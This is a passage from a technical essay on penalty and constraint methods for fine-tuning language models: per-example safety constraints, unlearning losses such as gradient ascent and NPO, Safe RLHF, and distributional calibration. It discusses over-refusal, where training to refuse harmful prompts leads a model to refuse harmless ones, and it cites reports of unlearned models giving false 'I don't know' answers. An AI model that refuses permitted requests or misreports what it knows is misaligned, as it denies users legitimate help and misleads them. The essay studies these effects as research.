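| Relaxed constraints, β = 20 | 73.0% | 46.8% |
| Per-example constraints | 99.8% | 45.0% |

At almost the same refusal rate, per-example constraints reduced helpfulness by 5 percentage points and the average constraint reduced it by 9. The average constraint was also less reliable. On a second set of harmful prompts, its strictest version gave harmless answers 96 per cent of the time in one set of results, but a summary elsewhere in the paper reports 78 per cent, with a spread of 30 points.

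The relaxed rows are relevant to penalty methods because the relaxed problem has the same minimizer as a quadratic penalty on each example with weight μ = 2β. For any given model, the smallest relaxation r that makes an example acceptable equals its violation, so the relaxation adds β times the squared violation to the objective. Hounie and colleagues solve the relaxed problem with multipliers, but in effect they varied a quadratic penalty from μ = 10 to μ = 40. Refusals rose steadily and helpfulness fell. At μ = 40, the model still failed to refuse 27 per cent of harmful prompts, which fits the prediction that some violation remains.

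This also suggests that the fixed penalty failed partly because it had no threshold. A hinge penalty on each example would test a fixed weight more fairly, but Hounie and colleagues did not include one.

### Over-refusal and untested weights

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too, a problem called over-refusal. Hounie and colleagues limited this with their second constraint, on harmless prompts. The fixed penalty gave both kinds of prompt the same weight, which made refusals far less probable than necessary on harmless prompts but not probable enough on harmful ones.

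They did not report how often the models refused harmless requests as β increased or the thresholds became stricter. They also used the same safety data throughout. The falling win rate is only an indirect sign of over-refusal, because a judge may also prefer the original model for its better-written or more complete answers.

The weights in these experiments were also small. The fixed weight was at most 10 in the ranking task and 100 in the tool-calling task, and the only weight tried in the safety task was 5. No one has shown what a fixed weight of a million would do when fine-tuning these models.

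The evidence is also limited because one research group ran all the experiments, and none of the models had more than about 7 billion parameters. The 600 held-out harmful prompts came from the same three categories as the training prompts: violence, financial crime and privacy. Even if a model refuses all 600, the 3/n bound allows a failure rate of up to 0.5 per cent on similar prompts. The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with one of a few set phrases, such as "I cannot", so they would miss refusals worded differently and could count an answer that apologized and then gave the harmful advice.

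Sometimes the constraints did not carry over to new prompts. On an earlier safety dataset, per-example constraints changed the probability of unsafe answers on the training prompts but hardly changed it on the test prompts. Hounie and colleagues then switched to about 12,000 examples from a different dataset, using only those on which all the human raters agreed. On another dataset, which paired preferred and rejected answers, per-example constraints ranked 5 per cent more of the training pairs correctly than a standard preference method, but both methods did equally well on the test pairs. A larger penalty weight would not have fixed this, because the penalty was already changing behaviour on the examples it covered.

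### Making a model forget a text

The developer's password problem resembles unlearning, the task of removing particular information from a trained model. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability of the next token in a training text. Gradient ascent raises −log p for the unwanted text, which is the same as minimizing log p. This loss has no minimum because log p has no lower limit.

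*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tested gradient ascent without any task loss, the extreme case of a heavy penalty. The model's usefulness quickly fell to zero. Its success at forgetting improved briefly, then collapsed too.

In the password illustration, the slope of log p with respect to the logit difference z is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as p approaches zero. Each step on this loss therefore lowers z by almost the same amount, even after the output has become extremely rare. A penalty on p itself has a slope of p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. In a network, every further step also changes parameters that the model uses for other text.

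Gradient ascent can reduce a token's probability by lowering that token's logit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that it can also do so by raising the logits of other tokens, which the model may then produce where they make no sense.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces log p with a bounded loss. Let p₀ be the probability under the original model and b a positive setting. For each unwanted text, the loss is

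(2/b) log(1 + (p/p₀)^b),

which is never below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making unlearning more stable. At the start of training, when p = p₀, NPO pushes log p down as hard as gradient ascent does. The strength of the push then changes to 2(p/p₀)^b/(1 + (p/p₀)^b). With b = 0.9, the value that *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses, the push is 22 per cent of its original strength when p has fallen to a tenth of p₀, and 0.4 per cent when p has fallen to a thousandth.

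NPO turns into gradient ascent as b approaches zero, so the choice of b matters. With b = 0.1, the push is still 67 per cent of its original strength when p has fallen to a thousandth of p₀. NPO also has no threshold, so z keeps falling, only more slowly. *Negative Preference Optimization* accepts that some divergence may be unavoidable and aims to slow it. *Unlearners Can Lie* still says that NPO, like gradient ascent, severely damages the model's usefulness and causes false "I don't know" answers.

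*BLADE* (2026) uses a loss that raises the entropy of the model's predictions on the unwanted text, meaning the model's uncertainty about the next token, but only up to a fraction τ of the maximum. Like a hinge penalty, the loss stops requiring more uncertainty once the model reaches that threshold. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the maximum entropy is log V, and the loss always lies between 0 and τ log V. With 32,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, it can't exceed about 5.2.

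*BLADE* also proves a bound on the gradient for each token, but multiplying the loss by a million multiplies that bound by a million. A bounded loss prevents the optimizer from reducing the loss without limit, but a huge weight can still make the first steps far too large.

### Safe RLHF and average harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains a language model to produce answers with high rewards. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, adds a cost model that scores how harmful an answer is. It maximizes the average reward, subject to a limit on the average cost, and adjusts a multiplier during training. Hounie and colleagues write that many later methods kept this form. Work in 2025 extended it to several costs at once, and work in 2026 extended it to separate categories of unsafe content.

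An average limit allows very safe answers to compensate for very harmful ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Using more cost models or categories narrows the groups within which answers can offset each other, but safe answers can still offset a rare and very harmful one in the same group. Hounie and colleagues found evidence of this problem in practice, where the worst violations were over three times as large with their average constraint as with per-example constraints.

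Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a hinge penalty of fixed weight μ. In their formulation, training maximizes

(average reward) − μ max(0, average cost − d),

where d is the limit. Their theorem states that the optimal solution exceeds the limit by at most ε if μ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The reasoning is short if rewards lie between 0 and R. Breaking the limit can gain at most R in reward, so the solution cannot afford a violation larger than R/μ. The theorem also allows rewards as low as −R, but the possible gain is then 2R and the same reasoning needs twice the weight.

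If rewards range from 0 to 10, a tolerance of 0.01 requires a weight of 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.00001 requires a million. When the conditions of the exactness theorem for hinge penalties hold, however, any weight above the multiplier leaves no violation. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and do not calculate R. Their guarantee also assumes an exact optimum, which an ordinary training run can't ensure, and limits only the average cost. "Certifiable" in the title therefore describes an idealized problem, not the model they trained.

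Human evaluators preferred the researchers' model in about 60 per cent of comparisons. But the researchers also changed the cost model, so this result does not show how much the hinge penalty contributed.

Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model applies to penalties of any weight. The model learns mainly from comparisons between pairs of answers. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a safe answer an unsafe score. In one example, a user sought sensitive information from government databases. The answer was a refusal that described social engineering, the manipulation of people into revealing secrets, as "dangerous and unethical". The cost model rated this refusal unsafe, so a heavier penalty would have discouraged it more strongly.

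### Quadratic penalties on a model's overall behaviour

Some requirements concern how often a model does something rather than any single answer. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) found that when Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter language model, wrote children's stories about a lawyer, the lawyer was female in only 18 per cent of them. They fine-tuned the model so that male and female characters would appear equally often in each of several professions.

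Their loss is the squared violation plus a small number ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Dividing by ε gives the usual quadratic penalty with μ = 2/ε, so their setting of ε = 0.01 corresponds to μ = 200. They prove that, if the model is flexible enough and some technical conditions hold, the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/μ, in agreement with the rule λ*/μ. For example, raising the share of one kind of output from 50 to 80 per cent has a multiplier of log 4, about 1.39, so μ = 200 leaves the share about 0.7 percentage points short of the target.

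A heavier penalty reduced the imbalance in the stories but moved the model further from the original. The imbalance was less than a third of what remained with an earlier method, and the sample stories showed no loss of quality. Of the six professions that Smith and colleagues left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

They also used a much larger weight, equivalent to μ = 20,000, on a model that generates pictures of wild animals. The shares of six species became much more even, but about 8 per cent of the pictures showed animals from outside the intended group, and some blended several animals. It is unclear from this experiment whether the size of the weight caused these errors.

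Smith and colleagues compared their quadratic penalty with an augmented Lagrangian only in simulations, where the model generated numbers from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. We can't tell from that comparison which method works better for a language model.

In another of their simulations, which is closer to the developer's problem, the goal was to halve the probability of a rare type of output using batches of 100 samples from the model. When the output initially appeared once in 100 samples, training removed 80 to 90 per cent of the error. When it appeared once in 1,000, training removed about half, and the results were worse for rarer outputs. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 90 per cent of batches contain no example of the output, so training has few examples to use. Smith and colleagues suspect that larger batches would help. For a known password, the developer can avoid the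 problem by computing its probability directly.
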